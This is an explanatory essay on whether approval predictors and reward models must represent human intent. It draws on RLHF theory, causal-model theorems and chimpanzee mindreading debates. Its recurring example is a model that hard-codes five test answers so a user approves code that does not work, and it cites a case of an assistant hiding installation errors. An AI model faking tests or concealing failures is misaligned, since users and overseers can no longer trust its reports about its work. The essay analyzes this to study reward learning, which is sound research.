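# Whether predicting human approval requires first modeling human intent

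## What approval and intent are, and what "requires" can mean

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict a very large body of human text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers then usually collect human judgments of the model's answers and train it further on those judgments, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both stages, a model does better if it can predict what people will judge good.

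Researchers disagree about what predicting approval requires. On one view, a model can predict a person's verdicts across many situations only by working out what she wants, believes and tends to overlook, so a model that predicts approval well must already represent her intent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, where he expected a good predictor to infer "desired outcomes" as hidden structure behind people's behavior. People who hold this view often add that intent is the simpler concept, since approval is intent with a person's mistakes mixed in. The rival view is that a model can learn approval directly from ratings, praise and complaints, without separately estimating what anybody wants.

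### The faked tests

A user asks a model for a program that calculates shipping charges and supplies five tests, each a sample order with its correct charge. The model writes code that recognizes those five orders and returns the expected charges without calculating them, so it produces nonsense for any other order. The user sees that all five tests pass and clicks thumbs up without reading the code.

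She is the judge, the person whose approval a model is trying to predict. Her click is her approval, meaning the judgment a person actually gives of an output, mistakes included. Approval can be a rating, a choice between two answers, praise or a complaint. Her intent is what she wants from the output, in this case a program that works, whether or not she can tell that she got it. She also has a blind spot, a feature of the output that matters to what she wants but that she regularly fails to notice or weigh. Here, that feature is whether the code calculates charges or only looks them up.

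"Regularly" matters in that definition because it makes a blind spot predictable. If she had misread one test report because the phone rang, the mistake would be noise that nobody could have predicted. An approval predictor (any model, or part of a model, that estimates how a judge will rate an output) can learn a blind spot, so a good predictor correctly forecasts a thumbs up for the faked code.

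Intent is easy to confuse with instructions and with what is good for a person. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. The faked code arguably follows the instruction "make these tests pass" to the letter. The paper also notes that even clearly expressed intentions can be faulty, so what someone intends may differ from what would be good for her. If this user already owns software that calculates shipping, she may be wasting her afternoon, but she still intends to end up with a working program.

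In a post called *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant distinguish actual preferences, meaning what humans want upon reflection, from procedures for evaluating preferences, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and time. Their example of a procedure is a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. Preferences upon reflection are more idealized than intent, though the two coincide for the shipping program. The distinction still applies to intent, because even a perfectly accurate model of the user's clicks is not thereby a model of what she wants.

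Some writers idealize approval too. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano had in mind the rating an overseer would give an action after considering it at length, and he granted that the overseer might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them. In this report, approval means the click a person actually made, not the one they would have made after more thought.

### Where a model meets approval

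Pretraining text is full of judgments of approval and disapproval. A page from a programming forum has a question, some answers and then reactions to them. To predict what follows an answer, a model has to predict whether the asker writes "thanks, that fixed it" or "this crashes on startup". Product reviews and arguments in comment threads also contain judgments that a model has to predict.

Developers can also turn these traces into explicit labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) scored answers on the question site Stack Exchange by the logarithm of their upvotes, with an extra point if the person who had asked the question accepted the answer. That gave them 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit votes gave 1.1 million more, and Wikipedia edits reverted as vandalism gave 1.4 million. Acceptance should be closer to intent than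 an upvote from a passer-by, because it comes from the person who had the problem and has probably tried the fix. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses data of this kind, with 385,000 preference labels from Reddit that count a comment as preferred if it outscored another posted earlier.

Conversations with chat models also contain reactions. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports 101 pieces of explicit feedback in 77 of 223 usable conversations from a public collection. Only 9 were positive. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 18 she pointed out the error and how to fix it. Those 55 reactions are evidence about both intent and approval, because they show what the user wanted and that she didn't get it, which is much more information than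 a bare thumbs up provides.

The other place where a model meets approval is reward-model training. Developers show a person two answers to the same request and record which one the person prefers. They then fit a reward model, an approval predictor whose scores they use to train another model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a component that outputs a single number. The standard formula linking those numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

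P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book that shares the survey's title, presents the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences.

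The formula doesn't specify what produces the scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a judge who sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and chooses according to how good she expects each result to be, given that belief. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages. A user who takes the lack of errors as a sign that the installation worked prefers the hidden failure to a visible one.

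The shipping program fits this version closely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the user values a working program at 4 and a broken one at 0. Answer A is the faked code, and its five green marks make her 95 percent sure that it works. Answer B is an honest program that works perfectly but fails one test because she mistyped the expected charge, and the red mark leaves her only 40 percent sure that it works. Her scores are therefore 3.8 for A and 1.6 for B, a difference of 2.2, and under the formula she chooses the faked code about 90 percent of the time. If she could see everything, the scores would be 0 and 4, and she would choose the honest program about 98 percent of the time, even though she wants the same thing in both cases. Her recorded choices, however many there are, determine only the difference of 2.2, not the values and beliefs that produced it.

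### Necessity, simplicity and order

"Predicting approval requires modeling intent" can mean several things, and people often offer an argument for one of them as support for another.

Necessity is the claim that every accurate approval predictor must represent intent. A single counterexample refutes it, and one is easy to find for a narrow enough task. A ten-line script that checks whether the test report shows every test passing will predict this user's verdicts on shipping programs very well without estimating what she wants. The claim is worth taking seriously only for a wide range of cases, with many judges, unfamiliar requests, recipes and cover letters as well as code, and too little capacity to memorize the answers. Anyone who asserts necessity should specify the range and accuracy they mean, because a predictor can do well on one range and poorly on another. Askell and colleagues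 found that preference training on public data transferred poorly to other tasks when they left out the usual text prediction, and they guessed that models trained this way tend to learn trivial features such as text length.

Whether predicting approval requires representing intent also depends on what counts as a representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, count any portion of a network's internal activity that one can predict from a feature's value, whether or not that activity affects the output. By that definition the requirement is met almost trivially, since a model that has just read a request for a shipping calculator surely carries some trace of what the user wants. This report uses a stricter definition, in which a representation is a pattern that carries the information and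 that later computation can use. A still stricter claim is that the model predicts approval by first estimating what the judge wants and believes. The alternative is that it predicts the verdict directly from features of the text that go with approval, such as green marks and a confident tone.

Simplicity is the claim that intent ("what the judge wants") has a shorter description, usually measured in bits, than approval ("what the judge will click"). Whether this is true depends a lot on what the descriptions can take for granted. Both are enormous if they have to include the knowledge about people that they rely on. If a model already has that knowledge, each description only has to pick out the right piece of it, and a click might be easier to pick out than a want because clicks are observable and appear in the data.

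Order is the claim that a model learns intent before it learns approval. To test this, researchers would set one standard of competence for both concepts, save copies of the model during training, and check which concept the model learns to that standard first. The result could differ between two models of the same size if their training data differed. Pretraining text already contains a lot of praise and complaint, so the fact that pretraining comes before the ratings doesn't show that the model learns intent first.

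Any one of these claims can hold while the other two fail, though necessity is the hardest to separate from the others. Suppose that every broad approval predictor has to compute intent in order to predict approval. A model then can't master approval before intent, but it may master both in the same stretch of training, each improving with the other, which would make the order claim false. Simplicity nearly follows from necessity if we count the bits needed to specify each computation from scratch, because a part of a computation can't take more bits than the whole, apart from the bits that specify which part to read off. Simplicity can still fail for a model that has already learned both, where we count only the bits needed to pick each one out.

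Only the simplicity claim holds if "the program works" is the shorter concept, but a large enough set of surface cues still predicts the clicks, and the training data contains many clicks and hardly any evidence about which programs worked. A model trained on that data would probably learn approval first and not need intent.

A model could learn intent before approval even if approval didn't require intent in the other senses. Suppose judges always click for the longer answer. Approval is then very short to describe, and intent is irrelevant to it. A model could still learn intent first if its developers trained it on a million requests and their outcomes before showing it any clicks. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar with toy networks, which they trained to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). When trained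 on both together, the networks learned the easy feature almost at once. But the experimenters could reverse the order by training the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one. The easy feature still took up more of the networks' internal activity, though by a smaller margin, so complexity and order each had an effect. The experiment shows that a more complex feature can be learned first under an imposed schedule, but not how often this happens in a language model.

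### Why the answer matters

If the judges caught every faked test in a set of ratings, "this program works" and "the judge will approve" would agree on every label. A reward model could fit the data with either, so something other than the data must determine which one it relies on. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports a similar case in image classifiers, where two features, such as color and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to read out of the trained network than the other, and it was the one that had been easier to read out before training. Sometimes the other feature even became harder to read out than it had been in the untrained network.

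If reward models behave like that, whichever concept is easier to learn may determine what the next model pursues. A reward model that learned "works" gives the faked code a low score, so training pushes the next model away from such code. One that learned "will get a thumbs up" gives it a high score when the judge doesn't read code, so training pushes the next model toward it. Going from image classifiers to language models is a large extrapolation, though, and "easy to read out of an untrained network" is not the same as "short to describe". Some real ratings also come from judges who were fooled. Intent predicts those ratings wrongly and approval doesn't, so intent would have to be meaningfully easier to learn just to make up for the errors.

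Even if predicting approval requires modeling intent, that alone wouldn't settle which way the training pushes. A reward model that uses intent to predict approval might represent that the user wants a working program, and predict that she will believe she has one and therefore click thumbs up. It would then give the faked code a high score, so the score would follow approval even though the model represents intent. Simplicity and order bear on which of the two concepts the score ends up tracking.

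Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with learning approval through a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, which people then review. If the system learned about transit and nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it learned what reviewers approve of, looking good is weaker evidence that the design is good, because human judgment was used both to produce the design and to check it. They compare this to a student who prepares from past tests instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they know the material. The user with the shipping program is in the reviewers' position. The more her model's training aimed at her approval, the less she can infer from her five green marks about whether the program works.

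## The argument that predicting approval leads to intent

People mostly do things because of what they want and what they believe, and clicking thumbs up is one of the things they do. The argument that approval predictors come to represent intent builds on that observation:

1. Approval is an act. A judge who clicks thumbs up, picks answer A over answer B or writes "thanks, that fixed it" is doing something.
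2. What a person does depends on what she wants and what she believes.
3. The wants behind her approval also drive her requests, corrections, purchases and complaints.
4. A learner with limited data and capacity that has to predict all of these acts does better if it works out the want once and reuses it than if it learns separately how each act follows from each piece of evidence.
5. So a learner that predicts a wide range of human acts well will probably represent what people want, and will use that representation to predict approval.

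The user who asked for a shipping calculator wants a program that works. That desire explains why she made the request, why she supplied five tests, and why she'll write an angry message when the faked code miscalculates the shipping charge for a sixth order. It also explains her thumbs up, if we add that she believed the code worked because it passed all five tests.

Some approval doesn't fit step 3. A user may click thumbs up to close a pop-up window or to be polite, which has nothing to do with what she wants from the program. The more such clicks there are in the data, the less it helps to know her intent. But the argument depends mostly on step 4, and because that step is a claim about what works better for a learner, the argument shows only that a representation of intent is likely, not that it is strictly necessary.

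### Christiano's version

Christiano made the argument while defending a proposal to train agents to take the actions a human overseer would most approve of. His undated Arbital post *Learn policies or goals?* answers critics who thought an agent should learn people's goals instead. They pointed out that the simplest description of a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is often a goal plus a world model, and that data about the world and human goals is plentiful, while feedback on individual decisions is hard to get.

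Christiano replied that an agent seeking approval can learn goals too. He asked the reader to imagine having to earn the approval of an alien overseer. One simple strategy is to watch how the aliens behave, work out what they seem to value, and help them get it. The second step could use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring values from behavior. The agent might not start with this strategy and might later find a better one, but in the long run it should earn at least about as much approval as the strategy would.

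The same strategy reduces the need for data on approval. Christiano thought the agent needed only enough of this data to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of whatever leads to the outcomes the overseer wants, and that the overseer also acts to bring about those outcomes. The agent could then infer those outcomes from people's ordinary behavior in many contexts. He added that the hypothesis about approving is a special case of the one about acting, since approving is itself an action. A person could infer both without seeing any examples of approval, and he thought a good predictor probably could too. He had noted in *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, that there are far more examples of one thing leading to another than of what a user approves of.

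The hypothesis about approval has to be revised to account for the shipping program, where the user approved an action that led to an outcome she didn't want. She approves of actions she believes will lead to outcomes she wants, so a predictor also has to estimate her beliefs, which are hard to separate from her wants by watching what she does.

Christiano's argument also leaves approval as the target. He described the approval-seeker as inferring goals in order to win approval. It would treat those goals as an approximation and depart from them whenever it predicted that users would object. Such a predictor would still forecast a thumbs up for the faked code.

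He also gave an example of predicting approval without modeling intent. He had recently written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. Instead of writing a rule, he could have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict which label he would give. The model would not need to represent what he wanted from the optimization. He thought approval-directed components were perhaps easier to build at the time than goal-directed ones.

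In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano assumed that future systems would eventually use data with superhuman efficiency, but he objected to more detailed assumptions about which features they would learn. His reservation matters here because the alien example shows that a capable learner could use intent to predict approval and would gain from doing so, but not whether training a network on text produces a representation of intent.

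### Counting the links

Psychologists and philosophers have debated a similar question about animals since the late 1970s. A chimpanzee that correctly predicts a rival's behavior may represent what the rival sees and wants (mindreading), or it may have learned only which behaviors tend to follow others (behavior-reading).

An idea from this debate, the intervening variable, makes step 4 more precise. Intervening variables are unobserved quantities that stand between observed causes and effects. Whiten (2011) used them to answer the title question of *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, a chapter first printed in 1996. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Whiten found that some behaviorist explanation could replace the mentalist one at every level. The behaviorist explanation is usually considered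 more economical in simple cases, but mental states give the more efficient description once the network of stimuli and responses is complex enough.

Suppose a learner has six kinds of evidence about the shipping user: the wording of her request, her tests, her earlier messages, her job, her deadline and the software she already owns. It has to predict five kinds of reaction: further requests, corrections, purchases, complaints and approval. If it learns directly how each reaction depends on each kind of evidence, it has 6 × 5 = 30 links to learn. If it uses all the evidence to estimate what she wants, and bases every prediction on that estimate, it has 6 + 5 = 11 links to learn.

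| Kinds of reaction to predict | Direct links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (approval only) | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 11 |

With m kinds of evidence and n kinds of reaction, the intervening variable replaces mn links with m + n. If a learner predicts only approval, n is 1, so the variable adds one link however many kinds of evidence there are.

One variable is too few to model a person. If the learner uses two, a want and a belief, and each connects to every kind of evidence and reaction, it needs 22 links, which is still fewer than the 30 direct links. With three variables it needs 33, so direct links would be better. But the limit is this low only because the example is small. With a thousand kinds of evidence and a thousand kinds of reaction, there are a million direct links, against 2,000 for each intervening variable, so the learner could use almost 500 variables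 and still need fewer links.

The saving in links also requires the reactions to have a common source. If the user's purchases depended on her salary and her complaints on her temper, a model based on what she wants from the program would use only eleven links but would predict both badly.

A model with fewer links can be more accurate as well as shorter to describe. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains this with the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical rule that estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. The rule penalizes a model for each adjustable parameter, because extra parameters let it fit more of the noise in the old data. If every link is one parameter, the direct scheme scores better than the scheme with 11 links only if it raises the log-likelihood of the observed data by more than 19. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value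 of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) applies this reasoning to the animal's own model of behavior instead of the scientist's theory of the animal, and concludes that mindreading models have an adaptive advantage.

An approval predictor should be compared with the animal's own model, since the question is what the learner gains. But the arithmetic doesn't carry over neatly to neural networks, because a network has the same number of parameters whichever scheme it learns, and often has more than it needs. The count is best taken as a reason why training would tend to favor a shared estimate, though how strongly is unknown.

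### The behavior-reading reply

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, denied that attributing mental states makes behavior any simpler to predict. They criticized an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen the experimenter hide it. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand something about what others see and know.

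Povinelli and Vonk thought a simpler rule would be enough: a rival that was present and facing the food will probably go after it, and one that was absent probably won't. A mindreading chimpanzee would need this rule anyway, because it can't observe seeing or knowing and has to infer them from where the rival was and which way it faced. A mindreader therefore has to do everything a behavior-reader does, and more. *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004) makes this dependence central to the dispute, and Povinelli has since restated the case as the "Asymmetric Dependency Problem".

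Tomasello and Call answered that the skeptics need a different behavioral rule for each experiment, and that most of those rules explain only one experiment. Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, points out that the two sides mean different things by simplicity. Tomasello and Call want to explain many responses with a single concept, while Povinelli and Vonk want to posit fewer kinds of mental representation. Fitzpatrick finds Tomasello and Call's argument more plausible.

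In the example with the shipping user, both sides can be right about their own count. The scheme with a shared estimate has twelve items to represent instead of eleven, but 19 fewer links. For a learner that has to extract every link from data, the links are probably the larger burden. Povinelli and Vonk allowed that one could construct a set of data that would be simpler to explain with mental states. They denied only that the chimpanzee data were like that.

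A further objection is that a shared variable reduces the number of links whatever it stands for, so counting links can't show that it stands for anything mental.

The objection came from an attempt to settle the chimpanzee question by experiment. Sober (1998), in *Black box inference*, proposed a procedure for testing models with intervening variables against models without them, and his later work explains why the test needs at least two responses. If researchers record only how often one stimulus leads to one response, a model with an intermediate step and a model without one can fit equally well, but with two responses the models can differ. Suppose an animal in a given situation forms the thought "he'll notice me" half the time, and that each of two cautious responses has a 90 percent chance if it forms the thought and 10 percent if it doesn't. Each response then occurs half the time,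 and the two occur together 41 percent of the time. If they had separate causes, they would occur together 25 percent of the time.

Sober's example combined two experiments by Melis and colleagues. Chimpanzees stealing food from a person preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. If both preferences come from one idea about what the person notices, a chimpanzee that makes the stealthy choice in one task should be more likely to make it in the other.

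Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replied that a behavior-reader could also link the tasks. It might have learned that it can steal successfully when it isn't detected, where "detected" means only that something responds to its presence, as litmus paper responds to acid. Its responses across the tasks would then be linked without any idea of a mind. Andrews herself concluded that the dispute separates knowledge of behavior from knowledge of minds too sharply, and that a concept that groups behavior in the right way is sometimes itself a concept of a mental state.

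An approval predictor could have a shared variable that is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose it has to predict the user's thumbs up, her thank-you message and whether she ends the conversation, all within a minute of her seeing the green marks. One variable for "this looks finished to her" would connect the evidence to all three reactions, and it would be just as high for the faked code as for a working program. But it would be a poor predictor of her angry message on Monday, her request for a refund and her decision to hire a programmer, because these depend on whether the program worked.

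The number of reactions alone doesn't show that a shared variable represents intent. Some of the reactions must come after the user has found out what she got. Complaints, returns and follow-up questions often do, but a click made right after reading an answer usually doesn't. On Andrews's deflationary view, nobody has to show that the variable has a special mental meaning. The variable only has to carry information about what the user wants, including when she can't tell whether she got it, and the predictor has to use that information.

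Povinelli and Vonk suggested another way to find out what the variable is. A chimpanzee first learns by wearing two buckets that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets people wearing them and chooses whom to beg from. She has never watched anyone behave with those buckets on their heads, so a learned rule about behavior shouldn't help her. Researchers have since reported positive results on similar tests with chimpanzees and ravens. Andrews thinks an animal could pass by learning that wearers of the red bucket can't do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes an impasse in which skeptics have often faulted new designs, sometimes before anyone has run them. It also notes that simple neural networks have passed some of the demanding tests, which weakens the inference from passing to having a concept of belief.

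### Why the argument favors pretrained models

The count differs between a reward model trained from scratch on clicks and a language model trained on a large body of text. The reward model predicts only one kind of reaction. In the example, it would need six direct links, or seven if it first estimated what the user wants, so modeling intent would not make it simpler.

The forum threads and product reviews in pretraining text contain all five kinds of reaction, and people wrote many of them after finding out whether the thing worked. If estimating what people want helps a model in any training process, it helps in pretraining.

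Most reward models start out as pretrained language models, so the useful comparison is how many links each approach adds to what the model has already learned. If pretraining has already connected the six kinds of evidence to an estimate of what the user wants, predicting her click from that estimate takes one new link, compared with six to predict it directly from the evidence. The estimate saves no links when a model learns to predict approval alone, but it does here because the model has already learned it to predict her other reactions.

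Askell and colleagues found that preference training on public data transferred poorly without the usual text prediction, which is at least consistent with this argument. However, they didn't look for a representation of what people want, and text prediction could help in many other ways.

The advantage of using the estimate of wants also shrinks if one surface cue predicts the clicks almost as well, because a link from "five green marks" to approval is a single link too. Pretraining text is full of praise, so the model may also already have a variable for how people react to answers, and approval could be one link away from that variable instead. The argument gives a reason to expect that a pretrained model represents intent, but a weaker reason to expect that the reward model's score will depend on it.

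### What robust prediction implies

There is also a mathematical argument that a good enough predictor must have learned something about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered a system that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. A causal model of the environment specifies which things go together and what would happen if someone changed one of them. Richens and Everitt proved that a system which keeps performing well through enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, however its developers built or trained it.

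In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To keep judging the patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- The decision must not influence the things that determine the score. Forecasting a judge's click satisfies this if she never sees the forecast.
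- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the system would have nothing to adapt to.
- The system must perform well under every local change to the relevant variables and every random mixture of such changes. A local change replaces a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it or reversing it.
- The way of scoring must stay the same throughout.

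Richens and Everitt tell the system which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so without being told, the system would still need all the knowledge it needs in their setup.

Under these conditions, someone who sees only the system's best decisions can reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the score. This holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones, such as those where a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average.

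The reconstruction works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose a predictor has to forecast "up" or "down" for the faked code and gets a point when it is right. An analyst tells it that a software bug may record a thumbs down whatever the user clicks. While the bug is unlikely, "up" remains the best forecast. As the analyst raises the bug's probability, the forecast changes to "down" once a recorded thumbs up is less than 50 percent likely. If this happens when the bug has a probability of 4/9, then the probability p that the user herself clicks thumbs up satisfies

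(1 − 4/9) × p = 1/2, so p = 0.9

The analyst now has a probability that was not in the predictor's output. She can then add to the predictor's input that the user has learned to read code, and repeat the procedure to see how the user's click depends on what the user knows.

An imperfect predictor may switch a little early or late. If its accuracy is always within 2 percentage points of the best possible, the same switching point implies that p lies between about 0.88 and 0.92. Richens and Everitt call the shortfall from the best possible score "regret", and they proved that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it. They also proved the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

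We can apply the theorem to approval by letting the changes affect what the judge wants and what she knows. The table shows the verdict on the faked code, which passes all five tests, for four versions of the shipping user. In two of them, she wants only a mock-up to show at a meeting.

| | She doesn't read code | She reads the code |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a working program | thumbs up | thumbs down |
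| She wants a mock-up | thumbs up | thumbs up |

A predictor that relies only on green marks gets three of the four cases right. To get the last one, it has to combine what she knows with what she wants, because neither determines the verdict alone. The theorem requires success on many more cases, including changes to how the code affects the tests and how the tests affect her beliefs. A predictor that succeeded on all of them would contain enough information to answer questions like "what would she click if she wanted the same thing but knew more?"

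The theorem assumes that each change is labeled as a change in what the user wants or in what she knows, but such labels are seldom available in real conversations.

Richens and Everitt's result also doesn't show how the predictor stores the information. They describe its rule for deciding as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but a table with an entry for every possible change would also qualify, without separately representing what the user wants. With only ten possible wants, ten states of knowledge and a hundred kinds of output, though, such a table would need 10,000 entries. Limited capacity therefore favors storing wants and knowledge separately and working out the verdicts from them.

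Networks sometimes store hidden causes in this way. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment in which a GPT model learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match. But legal moves follow exactly from the board, while a person's wants only make her reactions more or less likely, so training probably pushes a network less strongly to represent wants.

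The conditions also exclude a model that writes answers to win approval, since its answers change what the judge believes and therefore what she clicks. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, reaches the same result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions influence the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), also by Richens, Everitt and colleagues, extends this line of work to general agents, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends it to robust decisions under uncertainty.

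Robust prediction requires a causal model, but training won't necessarily produce one. Richens and Everitt stress that a system can't learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to determine one. Even unlimited data on how two things vary together usually isn't enough to determine which causes the other. Pretraining text helps because people in it describe changing their minds, learning that they were wrong and acting differently afterwards. A set of clicks without such histories contains much less information about causes.

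The theorem doesn't apply when the judges' wants and knowledge stay the same. A company might give all its raters the same guidelines and three minutes per answer. If none of them has time to read code, a reward model can predict their verdicts on shipping programs from the green marks alone. Richens and Everitt expect systems that adapt to a smaller set of changes to still learn some of the causal relations, but here neither wants nor knowledge changes. The reward model starts to make mistakes only when the company gives its raters more time or hires some who run the program on a sixth order.

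## Predicting approval without separating wants from beliefs

When hurried raters judge shipping programs by their green marks, their clicks still depend on what they want from the programs. But a model can predict the clicks without representing this dependence. It may store only the verdict that the raters' wants and beliefs jointly produce. If it can do so across a wide range of cases, predicting approval does not require first modeling intent.

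### Two users with the same rating

Suppose two users ask for a shipping calculator and both receive the faked code. Each sees five green marks and gives a probability of 0.9 to "the program works" and 0.1 to "the tests were faked". Person A runs an online shop, so a working program is worth 1 to her and a faked one is worth 0. Person B only wants to show the five sample orders at a meeting, so either program is worth 0.9 to her. If each user rates the code at the value she expects from it, the ratings are the same:

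A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

B: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9

A colleague then reads the code and tells both users that it only looks up the answers.

| | Value if it works | Value if faked | Rating before the reveal | Rating after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If its training data contain no such reveals, a predictor can store "0.9 for a shipping program with five green marks" and accurately predict both users' approval. Their requests may make it obvious which user is which, because A mentions her customers and B mentions her meeting, but using that difference wouldn't improve any prediction the predictor has to make.

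Many people with different values would give the same rating. If w is the value of a working program and f the value of a faked one, a rating of 0.9 requires only that 0.9w + 0.1f = 0.9. An instructor who collects examples of cheating for a class might value a faked program at 1.8 and a working one at 0.8, and she would also give 0.9. A thousand more ratings of this kind would only repeat the equation. A reveal adds a second equation, because when A's rating drops to 0, we learn that f = 0 and therefore that w = 1.

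Even if reveals occur, they may be too rare to matter much. Suppose one rating in a thousand follows a reveal, and half of the users are like A and half like B. A predictor that doesn't tell them apart does best by predicting 0.45 after a reveal, so it is off by 0.45 each time. Averaged over all ratings, this adds about 0.0002 to its squared error. If ordinary ratings vary unpredictably by about 0.1, they add 0.01, fifty times as much. A small reward model's capacity might reasonably be used for something else.

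The example shows that modeling intent is unnecessary only for a predictor that has seen nothing but people's first impressions. Pretraining text contains far more cases where people later learn the truth, so the example doesn't show the same for a predictor that has also read what they wrote afterward.

### What feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues worked out the general case. They put the judge's beliefs into a matrix, B, with a row for each observation she might make and a column for each thing that might have happened. Each entry is the probability she gives to that event after making that observation. A list, G, gives the value she places on each event. The product B × G gives how good each observation looks to her, and her choices depend on her values only through this product.

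In the example, B has the single row (0.9, 0.1). A's values are (1, 0) and B's are (0.9, 0.9), so they differ by (−0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the row by this difference gives

0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

which is why the two users give the same rating. The set of all changes in values that leave the feedback the same is called the kernel of the matrix. The reveal adds the row (0, 1), and the same change in values now shifts the rating by 0.9. With both rows in the matrix, no change in values goes unnoticed.

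Lang and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs determine her values only up to a constant and a change from the kernel, meaning a change that averages to zero under her beliefs whatever she observes. They assume that the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its steps, which rules out some of these changes.

How much this assumption helps depends on the case. In their software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The judge's choices reveal only the average of the values she places on the two outcomes, weighted by her beliefs about which one occurred. A learner could conclude that she loves installations with suppressed errors, and nothing in her feedback would contradict it. In another example, a silent log could mean that the assistant installed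 a package or that it skipped the installation. Here the feedback determines her values, because the only change to them that it would miss can't be written as a sum over steps. The inference therefore depends on an assumption about the form of her values, which didn't come from the feedback.

Ordinary reward learning isn't designed to recover G. Lang and colleagues showed that, given unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each sequence of events looks to the judge, provided the same events always look the same to her. This is enough to predict her choices perfectly. A network might still estimate her wants in the process, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

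They also used a simulated judge and four versions of the installation examples to test what a learner gains from knowing the judge's beliefs. Ordinary reward learning led to the wrong action in all four. A learner given the belief matrix chose the best action in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck, since their theory predicted that the feedback would leave the judge's values ambiguous. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. For example, if a learner assumed that A gave "works" a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.9, it would infer from the judge's two ratings that a working program is worth 0.9 / 0.88, or about 1.02, to her.

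When ambiguity remains, trying to infer the judge's values can backfire. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which acting on some values that fit the feedback perfectly led to worse behavior than aiming for whatever looks good to the judge.

Few people hold probabilities over every sequence of events that could have produced a log file. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. The judge believes an output has a certain amount of each feature, and her rating is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature.

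A few ratings can be enough to work out a person's values if her beliefs are known. In one example, a child rates stories that differ in four features. She gives a 1 to a story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lessons, and a 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. So each unit of non-linear storytelling must be worth 2 to her, and each unit of moral lessons −1. Her ratings of two more stories give her values for rule-breaking and scariness.

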